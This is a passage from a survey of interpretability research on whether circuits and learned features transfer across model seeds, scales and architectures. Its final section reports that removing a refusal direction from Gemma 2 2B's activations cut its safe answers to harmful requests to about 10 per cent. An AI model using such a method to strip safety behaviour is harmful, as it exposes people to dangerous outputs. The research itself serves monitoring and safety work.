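Even in Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary, a latent's effects in one model agreed only moderately with its effects in another. To find out how a model uses its features, researchers trace circuits. The best-studied circuits in language models consist mainly of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, called its attention, that sets how much the head copies from that token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

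A standard test case is a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 small's solution to 26 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Previous-token heads and induction heads provide another way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers lower the score of the names they attend to, and backup name movers take over if researchers remove the regular ones.

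Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer with a method called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only a chosen set of later components. If this made "Mary" less likely relative to "John", that connection was part of the circuit.

### Four things that can match

Suppose a successor also completes the sentence with "Mary". The claim that the circuit has carried over could mean any of four things. The weakest is that the successor solves the same task, which can be checked from its outputs alone. It might also use the same algorithm (find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other). It might carry out that algorithm with the same types of component, such as name movers and S-inhibition heads. Those components might even be in the same places, so that head 9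 of layer 9 is a name mover in both models.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes a similar list of five "axes of correspondence". Components in two models can have the same function, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in the same way, form at the same point in training, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. Trott thinks only a match in function is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same. An exact match in position would be surprising, because the order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons.

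To test the framework, Trott looked for previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one, in four small Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters). Each model had nine training runs that differed only in random seed, and Trott checked each run at 16 points in training. In nearly every run, such a head appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. The heads' growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate highly, so these figures add little to the finding that the timing matched.

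The heads' positions matched less well. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate any of them, so the study doesn't show whether they contribute to predictions in the same way.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ran ablations across six networks of 51 million parameters, identical except for the seed, that had learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In one network, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while ablating four other heads in that layer made no difference. In another, the important heads that Xu found were in the last two layers, and ablating them cut accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent. Ablating the heads at the same positions in the first network had almost no effect.

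In the reverse swap, ablating the first network's four head positions in the second network did lower accuracy, to 25 per cent, and Xu concludes that both networks use those heads. But the only random control for the second network used heads from its last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done the same damage.

Both studies suggest that researchers should expect to search for a circuit's location again whenever a developer retrains a model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) also warns scientists who use such models to study the world. A circuit from a model trained on disease data is not a reliable account of the disease unless it recurs in models trained from different random starting weights.

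### Evidence that the algorithm persists

Early comparisons suggested that everything about a circuit except its location carries over between models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated Wang and colleagues' analysis on GPT-2 medium and found all the same components.

Merullo and colleagues then used the circuit to improve the model on a different task. GPT-2 medium read a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and had to give the colour of one item. It was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Of the 32 heads that mattered most, 25 were also among the most important for the names task. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, so the researchers forced three of them and a negative name mover to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to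 93.7 per cent. The intervention required knowing the right answers, so it was not a practical repair, but the researchers had used a circuit from a smaller model to make a correct prediction about a larger one.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model continued to solve the task with other heads.

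To see whether the algorithm had also changed, they measured each link in the chain for the names task. For the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers, for example, they divided the effect of disrupting the S-inhibition heads by the effect of disrupting every head that feeds the name movers. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. The scores stayed steady when individual heads changed function, and were also high in the larger models. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task, so the smallest model they checked had 160 million parameters.

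The study by Tigges and colleagues is the best evidence that an algorithm can persist even when different attention heads come to carry it out. But it covers only one algorithm in one family of models, all with the same training data and nearly the same design. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show a different pattern.

In a smaller run of continued training, even the heads stayed the same. Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training switched from one collection of English web text to another, and found the same five induction heads after about half a billion more tokens. This is compatible with the result from Tigges and colleagues, whose model lost its name mover over a period about fifty times longer.

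Heads of the same type can still have different effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to all the names and lower the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found that the equivalent head attends only to the repeated name and lowers the score of the wrong answer, which made it the most important head for the task. Tigges and colleagues also found that heads of this type help in the Pythia models. A researcher who knew only a head's type could not have predicted whether ablating it would make the model better or worse at the task.

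The largest model in this early work was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of a correct multiple-choice answer to the matching letter. The standard methods worked at that size and identified a small set of attention heads and other components. Part of the explanation was a feature for "the Nth item in a list", but this only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random labels. The study shows that methods can carry over to a much larger model, but it did not compare one model's circuit with another's.

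### Three models, four tasks

The strongest evidence against transfer is Xu's paper of June 2026. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The tasks were the names task and three others:

- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
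- **Successor:** give the next item in a sequence of days, months or numbers.
- **Variable binding:** read where two people live, then name the city of one of them.

For each task, Xu listed attention patterns that a solution might need, such as attending to the starting year, and selected the heads that showed each pattern most strongly. Xu then replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their averages and compared the effect on accuracy with that of doing the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers. The table gives the group with the largest effect and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

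| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Previous-token heads (−82) | S-inhibition heads (−32) | Name movers (−18) |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the starting year (−69) | Heads attending to the starting year (−1, but a smaller margin) | Previous-token heads (−6) |
| Successor | Successor heads (−38), then previous-token heads (−28) | Successor heads (−81) | Previous-token heads (−58) |
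| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city, after filtering (−16) | Previous-token heads (−32) | Previous-token heads (−38) |

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cases have the same main cause at a comparable strength. The last row, variable binding, comes close to a counterexample. OLMo starts at 79 per cent accuracy and OLMoE at 91, and removing the previous-token heads reduces each model's accuracy by about 41 per cent of its starting value. The models differ sharply on the other tasks.

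Some groups had effects that their attention patterns would not suggest. In Pythia, removing the heads that seemed to look up the right city raised accuracy by 37 points. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the text, and Xu suspects their output had been interfering with the task. Excluding such heads produced the group in the table. In OLMo, the same filter excluded the heads the task depended on, so Xu recommends ablating heads one at a time as well as in groups.

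The random controls also weaken the evidence for a few entries. OLMo's five successor heads are all in its first layer, where removing five random heads causes an average drop of 58 points. Xu reports that removing OLMoE's name movers has 34 times the effect of removing random heads, but this ratio is large mainly because the random average is close to zero. The random draws had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the 18-point drop from removing the name movers is clear but much less extreme than the ratio suggests.

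A bigger difficulty is that we can't identify a model's algorithm from which group of heads has the largest effect. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads start a chain that ends with the name movers. Another model could use the same chain but have more spare name movers. Removing its previous-token heads would then do the most damage, so the "main cause" would be different even though the algorithm was the same.

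Removing Pythia's name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut it from 90 to 38 per cent and made the model favour the wrong name on average. Xu infers that Pythia has an early route and a late route to the answer. Tigges and colleagues found name movers and S-inhibition heads at work throughout their range of models, which includes this size of Pythia. They measured each head's influence along particular paths, whereas Xu measured the damage that remained after the rest of the model had a chance to compensate. Still, Pythia's circuit probably differs from GPT-2 small's. Removing Pythia's strongest induction heads, which should pass on the previous-token heads' information, lowered accuracy by only one point.

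Whether a circuit appears to carry over also depends on the measure. OLMoE ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6 per cent of prompts, but its accuracy was 58.6 per cent because it often ranked some other word above both. Removing its S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the average margin between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore contributed in all three models, although they were the main cause in only one.

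Simpler components matched better in these same models. Xu found three or four strong induction heads in each, and removing them nearly eliminated the model's ability to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Removing the previous-token heads had the same effect, as expected if induction heads depend on them. These drops were small in absolute terms, because the models were right only 1 to 5 per cent of the time before the removals. OLMo, for example, gave only about 20 correct answers out of 2,000. Still, the two studies together suggest that models share many building blocks and differ more in how they combine them.

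### Did GPT-2 small fail the original task?

Xu says that GPT-2 small cannot solve the names task. In Xu's test, the model's top prediction was the right name 13 per cent of the time, and it preferred the right name to the wrong one 57 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time over 100,000 sentences. The 57 and 99.3 per cent figures are for the same measure, so a difference in scoring cannot explain the gap.

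The two papers probably tested different models. Xu calls the failing model "GPT-2 124M", which is the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Xu does not say in the June paper where the weights came from, but in a companion paper from May uses the same name for a model built with nanoGPT, an open-source reimplementation, and trained on a newer collection of web text. If the June paper used that model too, its failure is not evidence about the circuit in OpenAI's model.

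Wording can also change the score substantially. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 such prompts and counted an answer as correct only if its first word was the right name. The model scored 79.7 per cent overall, but 6.7 per cent when the object being given was "the keys". The wording of the prompts may therefore account for part of the 13 per cent. Model size is an unlikely cause, since Tigges and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model learned the task.

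If the explanation about the weights is right, the retrained model had several of the parts needed for the task but still could not do it. It has the same design as GPT-2 small, and Xu found strong induction heads and previous-token heads in it. A list of its components would have given the wrong impression of what it could do.

### One task, several algorithms

Language models are too complicated for researchers to list every way of solving a task. Listing them is easier for the clock networks described earlier. Chughtai and colleagues trained four of these networks, with different random seeds, on a clock with 113 hours. One used the step sizes 16, 30 and 56 (in units of 1/113 of a turn), another used 43, 49, 52 and 53, a third used 19, 25, 33 and 56, and the last used 11, 12 and 18. Only 56 appears in more than one network. In each network, these step sizes accounted for 95 to 98 per cent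 of the variation in the output scores.

These networks differ in their features but share an algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that the algorithm can differ as well. Let A and B be the angles of the two hours and C the angle of a possible answer. The "clock" algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two hours to get the angle A + B. Its score is the one given earlier:

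cos(A + B − C)

The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between the two hours. For 7 + 8 on an ordinary clock, the angles are 210 and 240 degrees, so the midpoint lies at 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The score is

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 7 + 8 but 0.26 for 1 + 6. For 1 + 7, the hours are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, so the factor is zero and every answer gets the same score. With 113 hours, no two are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite at one step size is usually closer together at another. A network with several step sizes can therefore use the pizza algorithm and still get every sum right.

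Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which of the two algorithms it learned, and that some networks ran several at once. Two networks with different algorithms could be equally accurate, and both could contain hours arranged in circles, so matching their features would not show which algorithm each one used.

McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which would make the clock and the pizza versions of one algorithm at this level of description. On a 12-hour clock, for example, only 3 o'clock leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 and remainder 0 when divided by 3. Each step size similarly provides an approximate clue that leaves several candidates, and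 the network picks the answer that fits all the clues.

Both descriptions can be correct, because whether two models use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. A vaguer description will always match more models. Knowing that "the network combines several partial clues" would help a researcher recognise the next network's solution, but not predict that it will be less certain about 1 + 6 than about 7 + 8.

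### Which match a safety claim needs

Much of the conflict between the studies arises because they describe circuits at different levels. Tigges and colleagues report that the algorithm and most types of head persist while individual heads change. Trott finds matching types and timing but less consistent positions. Xu finds that the type of head that matters most varies from model to model, which is compatible with a shared outline. The studies still disagree about how much of the GPT-2 small algorithm survives in models with different training data. Tigges and colleagues did not test such models, and Xu's ablations cannot settle the question.

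Different uses of a circuit need different kinds of match. A monitor that reads one particular head depends on that head's location, so a new team has to find the head again in the next model, which is fairly quick if that type of head still exists. A team deciding what to look for in a successor needs only the types to recur. The most demanding use is predicting behaviour in untested situations, such as "this model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises the danger, so it will also refuse unfamiliar ones". For that prediction to carry over, the algorithm has to match in detail.

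Even within one model, a good account of a circuit may not predict how the model handles altered inputs. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat both names, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. The published algorithm drops repeated names, so it would have no name left to output, yet the model still preferred the right name about 89 per cent of the time. A fresh search found a circuit with all the heads of the published one and 92 per cent of its connections, plus some new connections from other words.

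The isolated circuit was also misleading because it favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did on these sentences, by 2.7 to 2.1. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which switched off everything outside the circuit. That also blocked the signal from the second "Mary", so the circuit could suppress only "John". For the same reason, a team that tests a safety mechanism in isolation could overestimate its reliability.

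A network can rely on the same heads for a task and still become much less reliable at it. In the first of Xu's networks trained to recall code words, the same four heads were essential at training steps 800 and 4,000. Between those steps, accuracy fell from 98 to 84 per cent on ordinary prompts and from 94 to 22 per cent on prompts with longer gaps and distracting words. A researcher who confirmed the circuit's location and tested only ordinary prompts would have missed most of the change.

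For a safety claim about a successor, the most useful thing to carry over is a set of inputs on which the possible algorithms would behave differently. For the clock and pizza algorithms, these are pairs of nearly opposite hours. For the names task, they include sentences that repeat both names. For refusals, they might be harmless requests that use alarming words and dangerous requests that avoid them. Researchers can run the same inputs on each new model, and ablate the suspected heads as they do, even if the old circuit's location is no longer useful.

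## What happens when the architecture changes?

In July 2026, the Korean company Upstage presented Solar Open 2, the successor to Solar Open 1. The two models have the same tokenizer, the same number of layers (48) and activations of the same length (4,096 entries). But Upstage carried over only 5.69 billion of the old model's 102 billion weights, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Most of the old weights did not fit the new design. Upstage had replaced ordinary attention in 36 layers with a mechanism that needs less computation, and had removed the signal that gave attention the distance between two tokens. It had also raised the number of experts, groups of neurons that each process only some of the tokens, from 128 to 320.

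In a test on a somewhat smaller version of the model, the copied weights still cut the text needed to reach a given training loss from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion tokens. But Upstage then trained the full model on about 12 trillion tokens, so this saving is weak evidence that the old features survived.

Analyses of the old model also depend on its design. A circuit made of attention heads can carry over only to a model that has attention heads. A dictionary works only on activations of a fixed length, and the layer they come from must have a counterpart in the new model. A finding about positions, such as "this head attends to the preceding token", requires the new model to divide text into tokens the same way and its attention to keep a separate entry for each token.

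Methods depend much less on the architecture. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) used one procedure to train dictionaries for seven models with several architectures, although it trained a separate dictionary for each layer of each model. Running a dictionary on a model with a different architecture doesn't always cause an obvious error. Qwen3-8B is an ordinary Transformer with 36 layers, while Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, three-quarters of which use the kind of attention that takes less compute. A dictionary made for one would still run on the other, because both have activations with 4,096 entries.

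Outsiders know these details because the developers published them. The designs of most closed frontier models are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the architecture changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The evidence on architecture comes from open models.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Each block of a Transformer has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, whose neurons process one token at a time. In a dense model, every neuron works on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons into experts, and a small network called a router picks a few experts for each token. For an input x, the layer's output is

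y = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + pₙEₙ(x)

Here Eᵢ is an expert and pᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for experts it doesn't pick. Solar Open 2 picks 8 of its 320 experts for each token and adds one that is always active, so it uses 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters at a time. According to the ByteByteGo newsletter article *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight frontier model of 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts.

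Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, directly compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, but on a very small scale. Each model had five layers and the same number of active parameters. They trained both on about a billion tokens, split equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. A crosscoder trained on the third layer of both models explained about 87 per cent of the variance. It had 18,940 latents that counted as shared, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learned fewer features of its own, and that these were more specialised.

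The researchers got these counts by comparing the length of each latent's direction in the two models. They counted a latent as dense-only if its direction in the mixture of experts was less than 60 per cent as long as in the dense model, so a dense-only latent could still have some role in the mixture of experts. When researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, the latents usually form three separate groups. Here they did not, so moving the cut-off would change the counts.

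The number of shared latents is also uncertain. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular, and Chaudhari and colleagues inferred from this that it overestimated the overlap. But they had trained the models independently, and a feature can have unrelated directions in two such models, as the rotated layer showed. They then forced some latents to have the same direction in both models, which is hard to justify when the coordinates differ. The latents specific to the mixture of experts also fired more often than the shared ones, which fits poorly with the idea that the specific latents are more specialised. The researchers did not examine what the latents respond to, or train a second dense model to see how many differences a new random seed alone would produce.

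The result is therefore only weak evidence about frontier models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

Researchers have better evidence on whether an expert is a useful unit to study. If one expert handled medicine and another handled code, they could label experts instead of thousands of neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models. They scored each neuron by its contribution to its layer's output on one kind of text, counting the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25 per cent. Two samples of the same kind of text had 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons in common, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples of different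 kinds.

For a typical subject, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts held an unusually large share of the subject's neurons. Together, these experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons selected for that subject alone, but they also held neurons for other subjects, so calling one of them "the medicine expert" would be misleading. The label would be meaningless in the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, where a fixed formula assigns each token to experts by its ID number, regardless of the text's subject.

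General theories may need revision as well. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that the account of superposition developed for dense models does not directly apply to mixtures of experts. In dense models, a small change in how rare or important a feature is can abruptly change how the network stores it, but they found no such jumps in mixtures of experts. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts at a time had more components that each respond to only one feature, which could make these models easier to interpret.

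Xu's comparison of circuits also included only one mixture-of-experts model, so it could not separate the effect of the experts from other differences.

### From Transformers to Mamba

Ordinary attention keeps an entry for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention and related designs such as Mamba replace these entries with a recurrent memory of fixed size. In Mamba-2, a common version, each token changes the memory m roughly as follows:

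new m = a × old m + key × value

The factor a makes old contents fade. Suppose a text places Alice in room 2 and then Bob in room 3. If Alice's key is (1, 0), the memory is first (2, 0). If a is 0.9 and Bob's key is (0, 1), it then becomes (1.8, 3). Looking up Alice means multiplying each entry of the memory by the matching entry of her key and adding the results, which gives 1.8, close to the correct 2. But if Bob's key were (0.6, 0.8), the memory would be (3.6, 2.4), and the same lookup would give 3.6. When keys are similar, a lookup mixes the values stored under them, which is why such models are poor at exact recall.

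*Towards Universality* tested in 2024 whether Mamba, an architecture without attention heads, learns the same features as a Transformer. It compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a Transformer with the same tokenizer and training text. The researchers trained a dictionary for every layer of both models and matched each Pythia latent to the Mamba latent whose activity correlated with it best over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 when they matched against a second Pythia model with a different seed, and 0.81 when they matched against a second set of dictionaries for the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The true difference may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidates for each match.

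The strongest matches between Pythia and Mamba were mostly simple features that fire on a single word, letter or punctuation mark. More complex features typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8, and individual neurons hardly matched. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 3 of Pythia's 12 usually appeared around layer 6 of Mamba's 24.

The researchers also found a version of the induction circuit in Mamba. In a Transformer that has processed "Mrs Dalloway", a previous-token head copies information about "Mrs" to the position of "Dalloway", and an induction head finds that position when "Mrs" appears again. Mamba instead blends neighbouring tokens, and its layer 17 writes the pair into memory one token after "Dalloway". A later "Mrs" retrieves it. The algorithm is the same, but a researcher looking for previous-token heads in Mamba would have found none,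 and even one studying layer 17 could have missed the write by checking at "Dalloway" instead of one token later.

### Hybrids

Many recent models, including Solar Open 2 and Qwen3.5, are hybrids that combine a few ordinary attention layers with many recurrent layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters that combines Mamba, attention and mixture-of-experts layers.

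One important finding from Transformers, that attention heads look up facts in the text, also holds in hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrent layers. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, gave twelve dense and hybrid models puzzles such as "The ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the garden. Where is the ball?" They copied the activation at the last token of one story into another story that put Alice somewhere else. The model should then give her location in the second story if the activation contained "Alice", or her location in the first if it already contained the answer. In all twelve models, the switch from "Alice" to a location happened mainly at layers with attention. In the four hybrids examined more closely, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward to the attention layer that used it.

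Some hybrids also had a second route. Kale and colleagues changed Alice's location in the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the new location by 1.3 to 2.7, though it rarely changed the model's top answer. One of the four was Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which NVIDIA made by shrinking a 12-billion-parameter model that showed no such effect. A route can therefore appear in a successor even when the type of architecture stays the same.

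In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) moved part of a circuit from one hybrid model to another. Their models read eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and had to give the partner of one word. In Qwen3.5-9B, a block of three linear-attention layers determines which word the next attention layer looks up. When they replaced this block's output with its output for a question about another word, the model answered that other question 99 per cent of the time.

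They then removed the corresponding block from Granite 4.0, an IBM hybrid with a different recurrent design, and inserted Qwen's block, with fitted linear maps at both ends. The table gives the share of correct answers. For the last row, they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after the first attention layer that does the lookup, so that later layers could not compensate. Cut off this way, it scored 75 per cent without the swap.

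| Block moved from | To | Block removed | Block replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 1% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 46% |

This is stronger evidence than matching features, because the transplanted block has to function inside the new model. Replacing the block with a simple linear map never gave more than 30 per cent. But the task is artificial, and the last row shows that a transplant can fail when one model spreads the task across more blocks than the other. The number of blocks also changes with size, from one directing the lookup in Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters to several in the two larger models. Removing those blocks did not change accuracy in the dense 27-billion-parameter model but cut it to 34 per cent in the 35-billion-parameter mixture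 of experts.

An analysis that covers only attention heads can miss important behaviour in a hybrid. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had two small hybrids read a text, then deleted either the entries kept by attention or the recurrent memory before asking a question. With only attention's entries, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at looking up items, but with only the recurrent memory they kept none. For an instruction such as "Answer only in French", the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their success at following it with only the recurrent memory, and about 1 per cent with only attention's entries. A model left with only attention's entries could correctly name French as the requested language while answering in English.

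Because deleting half of a model's memory puts the model in an unnatural state, Afendulev and colleagues also combined attention's entries from one text with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer took its fact from the first text and its language from the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5, where attention contributes more to retrieval and recurrent layers contribute more to predicting ordinary text. The complete failure of lookup without attention may still be compatible with the second route that Kale and colleagues found, because they measured shifts in the odds, in different models, and a small shift need not produce a correct answer.

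None of these studies tested refusals, but if refusals work like the choice of language, a team that reuses its list of refusal heads on a hybrid model could miss most of the mechanism. Features may transfer to hybrids more easily than circuits, since Ognev and colleagues attached a hybrid to their shared dictionary with little loss.

### Compressed attention and parallel streams

Like ordinary attention, DeepSeek-V4's attention looks back at earlier text, but it merges the entries of several tokens into one. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that the token sequence therefore no longer corresponds to what attention reads. A finding such as "this head attends to the second name" has no exact equivalent if that name shares an entry with its neighbours. Findings about nearby words are more likely to carry over, because some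 of DeepSeek-V4's attention layers also keep separate entries for the most recent tokens.

The model's other change affects dictionaries. In most Transformers, each layer F adds its output to a single running activation, called the residual stream:

new x = x + F(x)

DeepSeek-V4 has several such streams in parallel. With X for all of them together, the rule becomes

new X = BX + C F(AX)

A blends the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. Suppose there are two streams, (4, 0) and (2, 2), and A averages them. The layer receives (3, 1), the activation of the French programming tutorial. A dictionary applied only to the first stream would give 4 for French and 0 for code. One applied to the layer's input would give the right values, but A depends on the text, so the same streams can produce different inputs.

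*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several. The difficulty may be smaller in practice. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) trained crosscoders on a model with four streams and found that, from layer 4 onward, one stream held most of the feature activity. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect feature directions to persist. It argues that models need them wherever layers communicate through linear maps. DeepSeek-V4's layers still communicate this way, although the maps vary with the input.

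DeepSeek changed the design again within the year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with a 20-layer encoder, a 20-layer decoder, and a new version of compressed attention.

### What survives each change

The table assumes that the developer also retrains the model, so researchers need a new or adapted dictionary in every case.

| Change | Likely to survive | Must be redone | Basis |
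|---|---|---|---|
| Dense to mixture of experts | Dictionary-training methods, many features | Findings about individual neurons and how they divide the work | Evidence for the methods, weak evidence from five-layer models for the features |
| Transformer to hybrid | Common features, lookup by attention | Circuit locations, and any account of behaviour that covers only attention | Evidence from open models, mostly on artificial tasks |
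| Separate to compressed attention entries | Findings about nearby words | Findings about attention to single distant tokens | Argument only |
| One residual stream to several | Features as directions | The choice of where to read activations | Mostly argument, with evidence from one four-stream model |
| New tokenizer | Features that concern meaning | Findings tied to token positions, latents for word fragments | Evidence from shared dictionaries for the features, argument for the rest |

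## Comparing a model with a successor built on the same weights

A developer who trains an existing model further, instead of starting again, avoids most of these obstacles. A dictionary built for the old model may need only minor changes. Researchers can also subtract one model's activations from the other's, but it is hard to work out which differences matter.

### How well an old dictionary survives

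In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained dictionaries on a middle layer of several base models and the chat models made from them, then swapped the dictionaries. The chat version of Mistral-7B had a prediction loss of 1.70 with its original activations, 1.78 when they were replaced with reconstructions from its own dictionary, and 1.80 with reconstructions from the base model's dictionary. The base dictionary explained 61 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69 per cent for the chat model's own, and used about a quarter more active latents. A small Qwen model gave similar results.

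Those figures exclude extremely large activations, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total and occurred mostly at line breaks and at the marker that opens a text. The transferred dictionaries could not reconstruct these, and the errors spread to the rest of the text. Transfer failed altogether in the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions differ in their weights much more than usual. A shared starting point therefore does not guarantee that dictionaries will transfer if later training changes the weights enough.

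Extra training solved the problem of extreme activations in Mistral. After 5 million more tokens, the base dictionary was about as good as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether its latents were still as easy to interpret.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. Switching from web text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, even in the base model. Switching to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from kinds of text missing from the dictionary's training data, and including chats from the start could probably reduce it.

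Good reconstruction can hide a change in which latents fire on a token. On 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, the base and chat models' activations clearly differed. The base dictionary still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well on those tokens, but only 10 to 50 per cent of the latents active in either model were active in both.

In a study of refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 latents that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five latents were on both lists. They then combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the chat model's direction cut the rate of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to about 70 per cent.

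They conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts. If so, a dictionary's directions can remain valid even when its labels are outdated. For example, a latent that fires on descriptions of poisons in the base model might also fire in the chat model on requests that the chat model is about to refuse. A team would have to relabel the latents using chat transcripts, but this would be much less work than training a new dictionary.

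Developers also compress models to make them cheaper to run. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma's middle layer, a dictionary trained on the original model's residual stream explained 87 per cent of the variance in the compressed model's, against 88 per cent for a dictionary trained on the compressed model. The gap was wider for the attention output (80 against 86) and widest for the feed-forward output (63 against 75).

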